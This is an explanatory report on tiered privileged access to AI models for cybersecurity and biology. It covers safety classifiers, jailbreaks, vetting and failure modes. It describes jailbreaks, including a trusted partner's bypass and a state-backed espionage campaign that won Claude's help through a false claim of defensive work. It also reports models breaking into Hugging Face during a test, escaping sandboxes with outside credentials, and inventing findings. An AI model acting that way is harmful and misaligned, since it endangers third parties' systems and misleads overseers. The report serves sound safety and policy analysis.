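# How Privileged Access to AI Models Gets Past Their Safeguards

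## Safeguards, jailbreaks and privileged access

Companies that offer large AI models to the public add safeguards against misuse. They train the model to decline harmful requests, run automated filters alongside it, set rules on who may hold an account, and look for abuse afterwards. Most people only ever use a model with all of these safeguards in place. Security teams, software vendors, safety testers, government agencies and the developers' own employees may have privileged access, which can mean fewer safeguards, more control over the model, or inside knowledge of its defences.

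The American company Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is one example. According to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model, but anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while users must apply for Mythos. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, runs a comparable programme called Daybreak. Such schemes have grown quickly. Anthropic began in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which was open to a small group of organisations, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). By that October, individual researchers on ordinary paid plans could also apply, under the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

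### One request through a deployed model

Suppose a security engineer learns of a flaw in her own company's server. She asks Fable 5.2 to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) to find out how much damage an intruder could do. Her purpose is harmless, and this kind of work is routine for penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems.

Her request meets refusal training first, since that is part of the model itself. Before release, the developer trains the model to decline certain kinds of request. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude to turn down questions about making chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) acknowledges that models remain vulnerable despite this training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, failing to refuse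 about one in twelve, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These tests consist of deliberate attempts to get past the training, so the rates do not carry over to ordinary traffic.

The next safeguard is the safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks both the request and the answer as the model produces it. In a post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups. Prohibited uses, such as building ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual use includes penetration testing and exploit development. Low-risk dual use includes scanning publicly accessible systems, and benign use includes debugging and patching. Fable's classifiers are meant to block the first two groups, plus some probably harmless requests as a safety margin. The engineer's request for an exploit is high-risk dual use, so the classifier blocks it.

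Classifiers protect models much better than refusal training alone, at least in the developer's own tests. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. It also used 23.7% more computing power and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38%. A later Anthropic system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), combines separate classifiers with simple detectors that read the model's internal activity. It uses a fortieth of the computing power of the study's baseline classifier and refuses 0.05% of production traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no attack drew out answers to all eight forbidden test questions in the detail that an undefended model would give. This was a high bar for attackers, since a technique that unlocked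 only one or two of the questions would not have counted as a success.

What the engineer sees next depends on the product. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable notifies the user of the block and passes the request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. For biology, the substitute is now Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In its safety documentation for Fable 5, Anthropic found that the model performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because the classifiers kept passing those tasks to Opus 4.8. Developers can also steer a model's reply by adding instructions in real time. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes this approach and says that replies are stopped altogether only in a narrow set of cases.

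Blocking inconveniences honest users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average at launch in June 2026. This figure looks much higher than 0.05% of traffic partly because a session can contain many requests, and partly because Anthropic deliberately set Fable's filters to catch more. The company has since loosened them. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic says the protection is equally strong.

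Developers keep logs of requests and responses and search them for patterns of misuse that no single exchange would reveal. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, which took effect on June 9, 2026, the company retains prompts and responses for 30 days on every platform that offers these models. The rule chiefly affected business customers with zero data retention, a contract under which the developer keeps no such record. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic concedes that the change has real drawbacks for its relations with customers, but defends it as a way to study jailbreaks and shut down successful attacks. Anthropic later relaxed the rule. Bonifacic (2026) reported in November, in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, that enterprise customers can now hold the prompts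 and responses on their own servers.

Account-level rules apply on top of all these layers. A developer can restrict or close an account that breaks its policies, and it can also adjust the other safeguards to suit the account holder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. Privileged access instead relaxes safeguards for approved users. If Anthropic verifies the engineer and approves her for exploit development, the same request should go through. Some prohibitions remain in every tier of Anthropic's programme, and the company reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at any time. But with the classifier relaxed, protection against misuse depends much more on the initial vetting and the later review of logs.

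### Jailbreaks and unrestricted models

A jailbreak, which some writers call a "bypass", is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Not every jailbreak matters. For example, users sometimes get Claude to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation starts. Anthropic doesn't try to prevent this because it publishes those instructions itself.

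How serious a jailbreak is depends heavily on its breadth. If a developer has trained a cooking assistant never to discuss desserts, a phrasing that gets it to produce only a pancake recipe is a narrow jailbreak, while one that gets it to produce any dessert recipe is a universal jailbreak. In cybersecurity, a narrow jailbreak might unlock a single kind of task, which limits what an attacker can do with it, whereas a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

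Developers concentrate on preventing universal jailbreaks and do not claim to have ruled them out. Participants in a public contest found one against Anthropic's first-generation classifiers. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (a state body that tests advanced models), private organisations and Anthropic's own teams later spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards on Fable 5, and at the end of June 2026 Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for that model. It still considered it likely that someone would eventually find universal jailbreaks, and suspected that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant. Anthropic says it aims to make universal jailbreaks very expensive to produce, keep other jailbreaks narrow, and catch successful attacks quickly.

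A helpful-only model is a version that the developer has trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones, and that it keeps for internal use. It needs no jailbreak. In the cooking example, it would be an assistant that never learned to avoid desserts and gives the recipe when asked. Such versions let researchers measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. They differ from products like Mythos, which still comes with a usage policy, monitoring and some blocks.

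### Why developers grant privileged access

The case for privileged access rests on dual use, meaning that the same capability serves both protection and attack. A company may scan its own code for weaknesses to repair them, while a thief may scan the same code to break in. Most of what a penetration tester does (gaining entry, acquiring greater privileges, moving from one machine to the next) imitates an intruder by design. Anthropic distinguishes the two by who does the work and under what authorisation. Neither is visible in the request, so a block that stops the attacker also stops the defender.

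*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask this, and so might someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system. A filter that checks only the text must either refuse some legitimate users or answer some dangerous ones. Explanations in the chat do not help much because anyone can make them up. Wybitul proposes checking something outside the conversation, such as an identity document, an institutional affiliation or a biosafety certificate, and matching the check to the sensitivity of the topic.

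It is hard to dispute that legitimate users lose nothing if a developer asks for verification only where it would otherwise have refused, since they can still accept the refusal. Wybitul also estimates that even a crude rule requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. The claim that safety need not suffer is weaker. It assumes checks strict enough to deter nearly all adversaries, and the paper is a proposal that does not test whether they would. Wybitul also acknowledges that the system has drawbacks, since it ties real names to sensitive questions and may shut out researchers in countries that do not issue the right certificates.

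Researchers at Google DeepMind took a similar position in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They suggest that developers ask applicants to state their intended use, much as universities review dual-use research, and that they verify customers' identities, as banks do to combat money laundering.

There is some evidence that defenders make good use of their access. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes a review of 27 software projects by two European Union cyber bodies, which used several advanced models, including OpenAI's. The software's maintainers assessed 88 of the potential flaws and confirmed 95% as genuine. OpenAI published the figure and has a product to promote, though the confirmations came from outside the company. The figure supports the view that blocking such teams hinders useful security work, but it is not evidence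 of how many attackers a looser system would let in.

### Who holds it

Vetted customers, the most visible group, range from individual bug hunters to large security companies. Some receive a different model. GPT-6 Cyber, for instance, is a version of Astra that OpenAI trained for authorised vulnerability research. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* lists Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco among the model's early users.

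Some customers get access to a model through a cloud host or a vendor rather than directly from the developer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude through their own platforms, and the safeguards there depend partly on what each platform supports. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* restricts access through Amazon Bedrock because Bedrock did not yet allow human review of automated safety flags. Vendors build a model into security products or use it to do security work for clients. A vendor's access can affect many organisations that the developer never vetted, so Anthropic requires separate approval for such services.

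Outside testers need access to examine a model or its defences before the public can use it. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR (a research organisation that evaluates AI systems) tested the model underlying Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release. Governments are also customers. OpenAI supplies cyber models to NATO's communications agency, to the EU's cyber agency ENISA, and to national agencies in France, Germany and Poland.

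Finally, the developers' own staff have privileged access. They build the models and the safeguards, and may work with versions that no customer sees. In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic noted that the order covered its own foreign employees.

### Five ways it can fail

Privileged access can go wrong in at least five ways:

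1. A vetted user misuses the access.
2. Someone else uses the vetted user's access, for example with a stolen account or key.
3. An insider at the developer alters the model or uses it for unauthorised ends.
4. A partner finds a bypass in the public version of the model.
5. The model itself acts harmfully while its safeguards are off.

The last of these can happen without anyone intending harm, and OpenAI treats it as a separate danger from malicious users. It happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. It later built a simulation of the test with tempting off-limits targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, without those safeguards, went after the targets in 56% of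 runs, and Astra in none.

Other recent models also show improvement. Help Net Security reports on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an enclosed test environment), most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. This trend calls for caution because Mythos 5.2 said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being evaluated. Anthropic admits that this makes the model's behaviour outside the laboratory harder to predict.

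The remaining failures involve people, and two of them are easy to confuse. In the first, a vetted user misuses a model whose blocks have been removed, which requires no jailbreak. If a penetration tester with Mythos access writes an exploit and uses it against a stranger's network, the classifier has not failed, because Anthropic had relaxed it for that user. In the second, a partner gets past safeguards that are still in place. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, did this with Fable 5, the version for the general public. "Jailbreak by a trusted partner" could describe either case, but a better classifier would help only with the second, while the first calls for stricter vetting and closer monitoring.

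## What each access tier switches off

An access tier is a level of access with its own entry requirements, permitted uses and active safeguards. A customer who moves to a higher tier must still follow the developer's usage policy, but the system refuses requests less often. The developer can achieve this by adjusting the safety classifiers around the model or by retraining the model itself. It can also apply the looser rules only to requests in which the customer asks for them.

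### Ways to loosen a model

Adjusting the classifiers is the simpler change. The customer gets the same model as everyone else, with the same refusal training, and only the filter around it changes. Anthropic's current scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, works this way. It adjusts only the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's existing models, according to the customer's tier, so a penetration tester with the widest access would still face the ordinary blocks on biology.

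Retraining a model removes refusals that changing classifier settings cannot. OpenAI used this approach for GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it released to a limited group in May 2026. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the company trained this version mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat the ordinary GPT-5.5 on every cyber test.

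In the same post, OpenAI compares replies at different levels of access. It asked for a working exploit for a published flaw in React Server Components, a widely used tool for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declined and offered harmless alternatives, such as a scanner for affected versions. GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote the exploit, along with a vulnerable server to try it on. OpenAI then asked for a test of the exploit against a live website. The trusted-access version declined, while GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool to do it and checked the tool against a local test server. In these examples, an approved defender could demonstrate a flaw in isolation but needed the more permissive model to attack a running system. OpenAI chose the examples to illustrate its policy, so they don't show how consistently the models behave.

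OpenAI also uses a setting that the customer sends with each request. In Daybreak, its current programme, an administrator must still enable the access for particular users or projects after approval. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user must then turn on a switch that is off by default, and software that calls the model directly must include the equivalent setting. Otherwise, according to OpenAI, the request gets the standard safeguards. The setting keeps an approved engineer's everyday programming under those safeguards, but it does little to prevent deliberate misuse, because anyone who controls an enabled account can turn it on. On Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, the customer instead selects the tier by choosing a differently named model.

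### How Anthropic arrived at three tiers

Anthropic started with a much cruder division. Under Project Glasswing, which it announced on April 7, 2026, an organisation either had access to Claude Mythos Preview or did not. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, examine compiled programs without the source code, and run penetration tests.

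Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its ability to find serious software vulnerabilities. The model had identified thousands, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic said that before a general release, it needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs.

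On June 2, Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, selected by how much harm an attack on their software could do. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The announcement also conceded that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough for a general release.

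A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described the release as part of a wider move by AI companies towards selective access. Because Anthropic still could not tell good users from bad ones, it blocked a wide range of security work for everyone using Fable 5 and kept Mythos 5, the version with fewer blocks, for Glasswing partners.

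Security teams outside Glasswing had a more limited option, the Cyber Verification Program. Its earlier version covered only the Opus and Sonnet models and had a single level of access. Anthropic described it as a free programme for professionals when restrictions on dual-use requests repeatedly blocked their legitimate work. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic expected the classifiers on Opus 5 to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5. Opus 5 could search source code for vulnerabilities by default, but its classifiers blocked penetration testing, exploit generation and the scanning of compiled programs. Programme members could have these restrictions loosened.

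In August, Anthropic added a way to use Mythos 5 without direct access to it. Claude Security, a product for business customers, runs the model over a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer cannot instruct the model to write an exploit. Anthropic argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model, and that the risk is much lower if the user receives only a patch or an alert. This is plausible for patches but less so for detailed descriptions of flaws, since attackers can sometimes build exploits from vulnerability reports, as Anthropic notes elsewhere. Claude Security limits this problem by scanning only code that the customer owns.

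On October 6, Anthropic merged Glasswing and the older verification programme. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that all three new tiers include Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, as well as future models. The tiers therefore differ in their safeguards. An independent researcher who could not get access to Mythos in the spring could now apply for it, but would face more blocks than a Glasswing partner.

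### Who qualifies, and for what

The table sets out Anthropic's three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations, and individuals such as independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug hunters | Organisations only: penetration testing firms, in-house and government red teams | Organisations only: teams with authority to test critical systems |
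| Work it allows | Incident response, malware analysis, building detection tools, assessing and validating vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, simulated attacks, exploit and offensive tool development | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, flight software and interbank transfers; research into the most severe techniques |
| What remains restricted | Offensive work that needs a higher tier | Ransomware deployment and tests of high-risk safety systems | The activities that Anthropic prohibits in every tier |
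| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |

In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), damage in the physical world, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. But it does not always block these uses technically. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* says that real-time blocks still apply to the most dangerous actions under Red Team Access, and that Specialized Access has the fewest blocks of the three tiers.

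Anthropic expects many companies that do defensive security work to qualify for Defense Access. It aims to decide on those applications within two days and on Red Team applications within two weeks. The identity checks and security requirements become stricter with each tier, and the US government helps review every application for Specialized Access. An applicant for Specialized Access, even one that operates a power station, must show that it has authority to test such systems and must list the activities that Red Team Access would not let it carry out.

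As an exception, existing Glasswing members move into Specialized Access without a new approval for the models they already use. Anthropic had chosen them based on the importance of their software, not on whether they need to attack a power grid. By Anthropic's figures, Glasswing had roughly 200 member organisations after the June expansion, if all the new ones met Anthropic's security requirements. The tier with the fewest blocks may therefore include many companies whose work would fit a lower tier.

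Some organisations may fail to qualify even if their work is legitimate, because someone less trustworthy could gain access through them. Anthropic considers whether a government could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and whether someone could divert the capabilities to another use. It is also more cautious with companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

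Approved organisations cannot always restrict Defense Access to the people who need it. On Anthropic's Enterprise plans, an administrator can assign access to particular roles, and organisations that use the API (the interface through which software calls the model) can confine it to a separate workspace. On the cheaper Team plans, every user gets access automatically and the organisation cannot change this, so a small company that applies on behalf of one security engineer also loosens the blocks for all its other staff on the plan. The higher tiers avoid this by limiting the number of users. If an API customer exceeds the limit, all of its workspaces lose the programme's access until the number of users is back within it.

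### Where the line moves

Anthropic's four categories of cyber request show roughly what the tiers change. They don't match the tiers exactly because Anthropic created the categories for Fable 5 and defines the October tiers by job and task.

Benign use, the safest category, includes fixing known flaws, reading logs, responding to incidents and analyzing malware. Everyone is meant to be able to do these things, but a classifier with a wide safety margin will stop some of them. In October, Anthropic still warned users of its public models that the classifiers might interrupt malware analysis, which Defense Access lists among its main uses. This tier therefore removes some restrictions on work that Anthropic already considered harmless.

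Low-risk dual use covers tasks such as scanning publicly accessible systems and finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic says it does not consider this category highly concerning, but Fable 5 blocked a large fraction of these tasks as part of the safety margin. Defense Access should remove many of these blocks too, because an ambiguous request is less likely to be hostile when it comes from an approved user.

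The largest change is in high-risk dual use, the category that includes penetration testing and exploit development. Anthropic said that Fable 5 would block these requests until the company had better ways to limit access to "known good actors", and the tiers are its attempt to create them. Defense Access allows a small part of the category by letting users confirm that a vulnerability is real. Red Team Access allows most of the rest.

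Whether Red Team Access unblocks a request depends more on the target than the technique. It doesn't unblock security tests of industrial control systems, the core of telephone networks or the systems that move money between banks. A tester needs Red Team Access to break into an ordinary company's web server, but Specialized Access to break into a power grid's control system, even if the methods are similar. The distinction makes sense given the consequences, but a classifier has to infer the target from the conversation, and users can describe it inaccurately.

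The category of prohibited use also appears to change between tiers. For the public, it includes developing malware, evading security software, controlling compromised machines remotely and removing stolen data, but few of these are on the list of activities that Anthropic prohibits in every tier. Red Team Access covers "adversary emulation", the imitation of a real attacker, which is hard to do convincingly without some of these techniques. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use evasion and data removal, and has said that it may add or remove items. An approved red team can therefore probably get help with some requests that Fable 5 refuses to everyone.

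Part of the boundary will move even if Anthropic doesn't change the tiers. Fable 5's classifiers aim to block the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find. As those models improve, they will be able to detect flaws that once counted as high-risk, so Anthropic will have less reason to stop Fable 5 users from finding them.

### Anthropic's test of the tiers

Anthropic measured how much each tier unlocks by running Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out multi-stage cyber operations. The model attempted each of the ten challenges five times under every setting, or 50 runs per setting. Help Net Security reports the results for the public setting and the two lower tiers.

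| Setting | Runs with a block | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| No programme access | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46, at some point in the run | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the model succeeded 67.6% of the time with no safeguards. Under Red Team Access, it succeeded on 34 of 50 attempts, or 68%. Red Team Access therefore gave users the model's full ability on these challenges, and the 16 failures reflected the limits of its skill.

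The results for Defense Access are harder to judge. This tier is for defensive work, and multistage operations go well beyond that, so the safeguards seem to have missed four runs (8%) that they should have blocked. All four succeeded. With only ten challenges, a single easy one could account for most of these successes. The other 46 runs were blocked "at some point", but the counts don't show whether that was early or after the model had already produced something useful to an attacker, so some of these runs may not be complete failures.

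ETV Bharat says the run without safeguards represents Specialized Access. If so, the benchmark cannot distinguish between the top two tiers. Its ten challenges do not cover whatever Specialized Access adds, such as the authority to test a power grid.

The results show only that, on these tasks, the public safeguards stopped the model completely, Defense Access stopped it most of the time, and Red Team Access did not stop it at all. Anthropic takes them as grounds for confidence that it can share advanced cyber skills safely with more defenders. But whether Red Team Access is safe depends on who holds it and what they do with it, which a benchmark of the model cannot measure. Anthropic also ran the test itself, on its own model and with its own settings. An outside group could repeat it with more challenges and count how far each run got before it was blocked.

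### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI began with a more open approach and added restrictions as its models became more capable. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 to reduce refusals for verified defenders. In April it added higher levels of verification, the top one giving access to a more permissive model called GPT-5.4-Cyber. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while only about 40 organisations were getting Mythos Preview. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that no one should be "in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

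Even so, OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted vendors, organisations and researchers, and did not offer it to US government agencies. Its successor in May, GPT-5.5-Cyber, went to defenders responsible for critical infrastructure. At that point, OpenAI divided access into three levels: the ordinary GPT-5.5, the same model with more precise safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised red teaming and penetration testing. Defenders on the middle level could get help with malware analysis and vulnerability research, but the safeguards still blocked credential theft, hiding from detection, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems.

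The Daybreak programme followed in June. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes it as a package of models, security tools and partnerships, with Trusted Access for Cyber as the system that controls access to it. In August OpenAI divided this access into two tiers. OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) describes Daybreak Blue as general-purpose models with safeguards suited to defensive work, and Daybreak Red as models the company has trained specially for cybersecurity. Individuals can apply only for Blue. Red is for businesses and other organisations, though some individuals may hold it as an exception.

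OpenAI published its own measurements of these tiers. It used advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits, bypassing a login or acquiring greater privileges on a machine. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* gives the share of requests that each version completed:

| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
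| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95% |

Blue made almost no difference on these requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes the Blue version of Sol as having no cyber guardrails at the system level, that is, around the model. If that is right, Sol's own training must account for nearly all of the remaining refusals. In Anthropic's test, by contrast, loosening the safeguards on Opus 5.5 took it from no successes to 34 in 50. The tests had different tasks and criteria for success, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, they help explain why OpenAI builds a separate model for its offensive tier, while Anthropic can offer the same models in all three tiers.

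The evaluation of Sol concentrated on the kind of offensive work that Blue is not supposed to cover, so the figures do not mean that Sol refuses 98% of defenders' requests. Blue supports code review, malware analysis and incident response. TechRadar could not verify the percentages independently, but they suggest that an intruder with a stolen Blue account would get little help with advanced attacks, while one with a Red account would get almost full help.

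### The limits on Astra

In August, OpenAI slowed development of Astra, its most capable general model. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reports that the company could not rule out that Astra was able to write working exploits for previously unknown flaws of every severity, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets. When OpenAI later made Astra available, it did not give the model the usual Blue treatment.

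By the end of November, the effect of a tier depended on the model the customer chose. The table shows OpenAI's rules for some models.

| Model | Daybreak off | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
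| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

A Blue customer who moves from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra gets a newer model but loses the relaxed safeguards. An independent researcher cannot get them back by applying for Red, because Red takes no individual applications. Anthropic, by contrast, includes Mythos in its lowest tier, with tighter blocks.

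The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch, says some researchers feel that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage, since attackers can use openly available models with the guardrails removed. This objection is strongest for tasks that those open models can already do, and weaker for tasks that Astra can do and they cannot, because blocking those may deny attackers something they can't get elsewhere.

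GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI introduced in November, also changed what the highest tier provides. In May, the cyber version of GPT-5.5 was mainly a more permissive form of a public model. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra does not refuse. Approved customers therefore get a more capable model as well as fewer refusals, and so would anyone who stole one of their accounts.

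OpenAI also used the training to add a restraint. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents the model as staying within the scope set by the researcher, and the model's training included a simulation of the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This restraint addresses a different danger from the refusals that the tier removes. It could stop a model from entering a stranger's network during an authorised test, but it offers less protection if the user lies about who authorised the test.

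### Google and biology

Google is mainly a partner and host in these schemes. It received Mythos Preview as a launch partner, and it offers Claude through its own cloud. On Google Cloud's Agent Platform, an approved customer must turn on its Anthropic tier separately for each project and agree to share data with Anthropic. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind recommended vetting users before giving them access to sensitive capabilities.

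In biology, the closest equivalent is GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for life sciences research. At its launch in April 2026, only qualified business customers in the United States could use it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*, the organisation had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against abuse, and limit the model to approved users. In May, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced access for vetted developers and US government partners working on defences against biological threats. Eligible organisations around the world could apply from September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026).

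Like the later cyber models, Rosalind gives approved users specialised skill. At launch, it scored only slightly higher than OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.4 on at least one public test, BixBench, which covers biological data analysis (0.751 against 0.732). Such scores indicate how useful the model is to a scientist, but they do not measure how many dangerous requests it answers that a public model would refuse. OpenAI measured that for Daybreak, and Anthropic measured it for its own tiers.

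## How users are verified and how impostors get in

Red Team Access let Claude Opus 5.5 use its full cyber skill on Anthropic's benchmark, so the safety of that tier depends heavily on who gets into it. Before admitting a user, a company can try to establish who the applicant is, whether they do security work, and whether the target's owner has authorised the task. Each of these needs its own check, because a penetration tester with a confirmed identity and job still has no right to attack a network without its owner's permission.

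In May 2026, OpenAI wrote that wider access would require more confidence in who was using a model, which systems they were targeting and whether the work was authorised. Identity is the easiest of these to establish because governments issue documents that prove it, while no comparable document exists for most security tests.

### An espionage campaign built on a false claim

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) shows what can happen when a model accepts a user's unverified claim about their profession. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes to be Chinese state-sponsored. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed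 a handful of successful intrusions.

Claude's safety training should have prevented this, but the operators claimed to be security professionals doing defensive work, and nobody verified the claim before the model acted on it. Anthropic estimates that Claude then did 80–90% of the tactical work, while the operators mainly approved important steps, such as moving from scouting to attack. In one sequence Anthropic describes, the model worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

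The model often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. This account comes from Anthropic's investigation of its own product, and the company sees only activity on Claude. Anthropic has little reason to exaggerate how easily someone deceived its model, but outsiders cannot easily verify the 80–90% estimate.

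The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company closed accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where appropriate and worked with the authorities. By then, some of the intrusions had succeeded.

The campaign took place months before Project Glasswing, so GTG-1002 got past ordinary safeguards, not a vetting scheme. An identity check would have made the campaign harder and given investigators a name to follow, but it might not have stopped the group, because a state-backed group may be able to supply genuine documents or register a company. A check on the claimed profession would have required the group to prepare more. The most direct test would have been to ask the targets whether they had ordered any security work.

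### What applicants have to show

The table summarises how Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Daybreak deal with each question.

| | Who is the applicant? | Do they do this work? | Is this task authorised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, individuals | Government photo ID, possibly a live selfie | Applicant describes their security work | User's responsibility |
| Anthropic, organisations | Business registration details and ID of the person applying | Description for Defense Access, outside evidence for Red Team Access | In-house and government red teams confirm that someone approves each test in advance |
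| OpenAI, individuals | Government photo ID and other identity checks | Intended use, as one factor among several | User's responsibility |
| OpenAI, organisations | Organisation details, possibly checked against official records | Description of capabilities and planned work | User's responsibility |

Both companies use Persona, an outside verification service, to check individuals. Persona stores the ID and selfie for Anthropic, which can open the records when it needs to. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI also looks at other signals, such as the health of the applicant's device. OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder for an impostor to collect several accounts with the same passport.

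Wybitul puts the one-time cost of this kind of check at under $2 per user. A check this cheap mainly deters casual abusers and helps investigators after an incident. Wybitul therefore recommends it for moderately sensitive topics, not the most sensitive ones.

When an organisation applies, Anthropic verifies only the business and the person who applies, and an administrator can add other users later. For the two higher tiers, added users must belong to the team named in the application, and the organisation must attest that it carries out background checks. The attestation is the organisation's own statement, so Anthropic relies on employers to know their staff.

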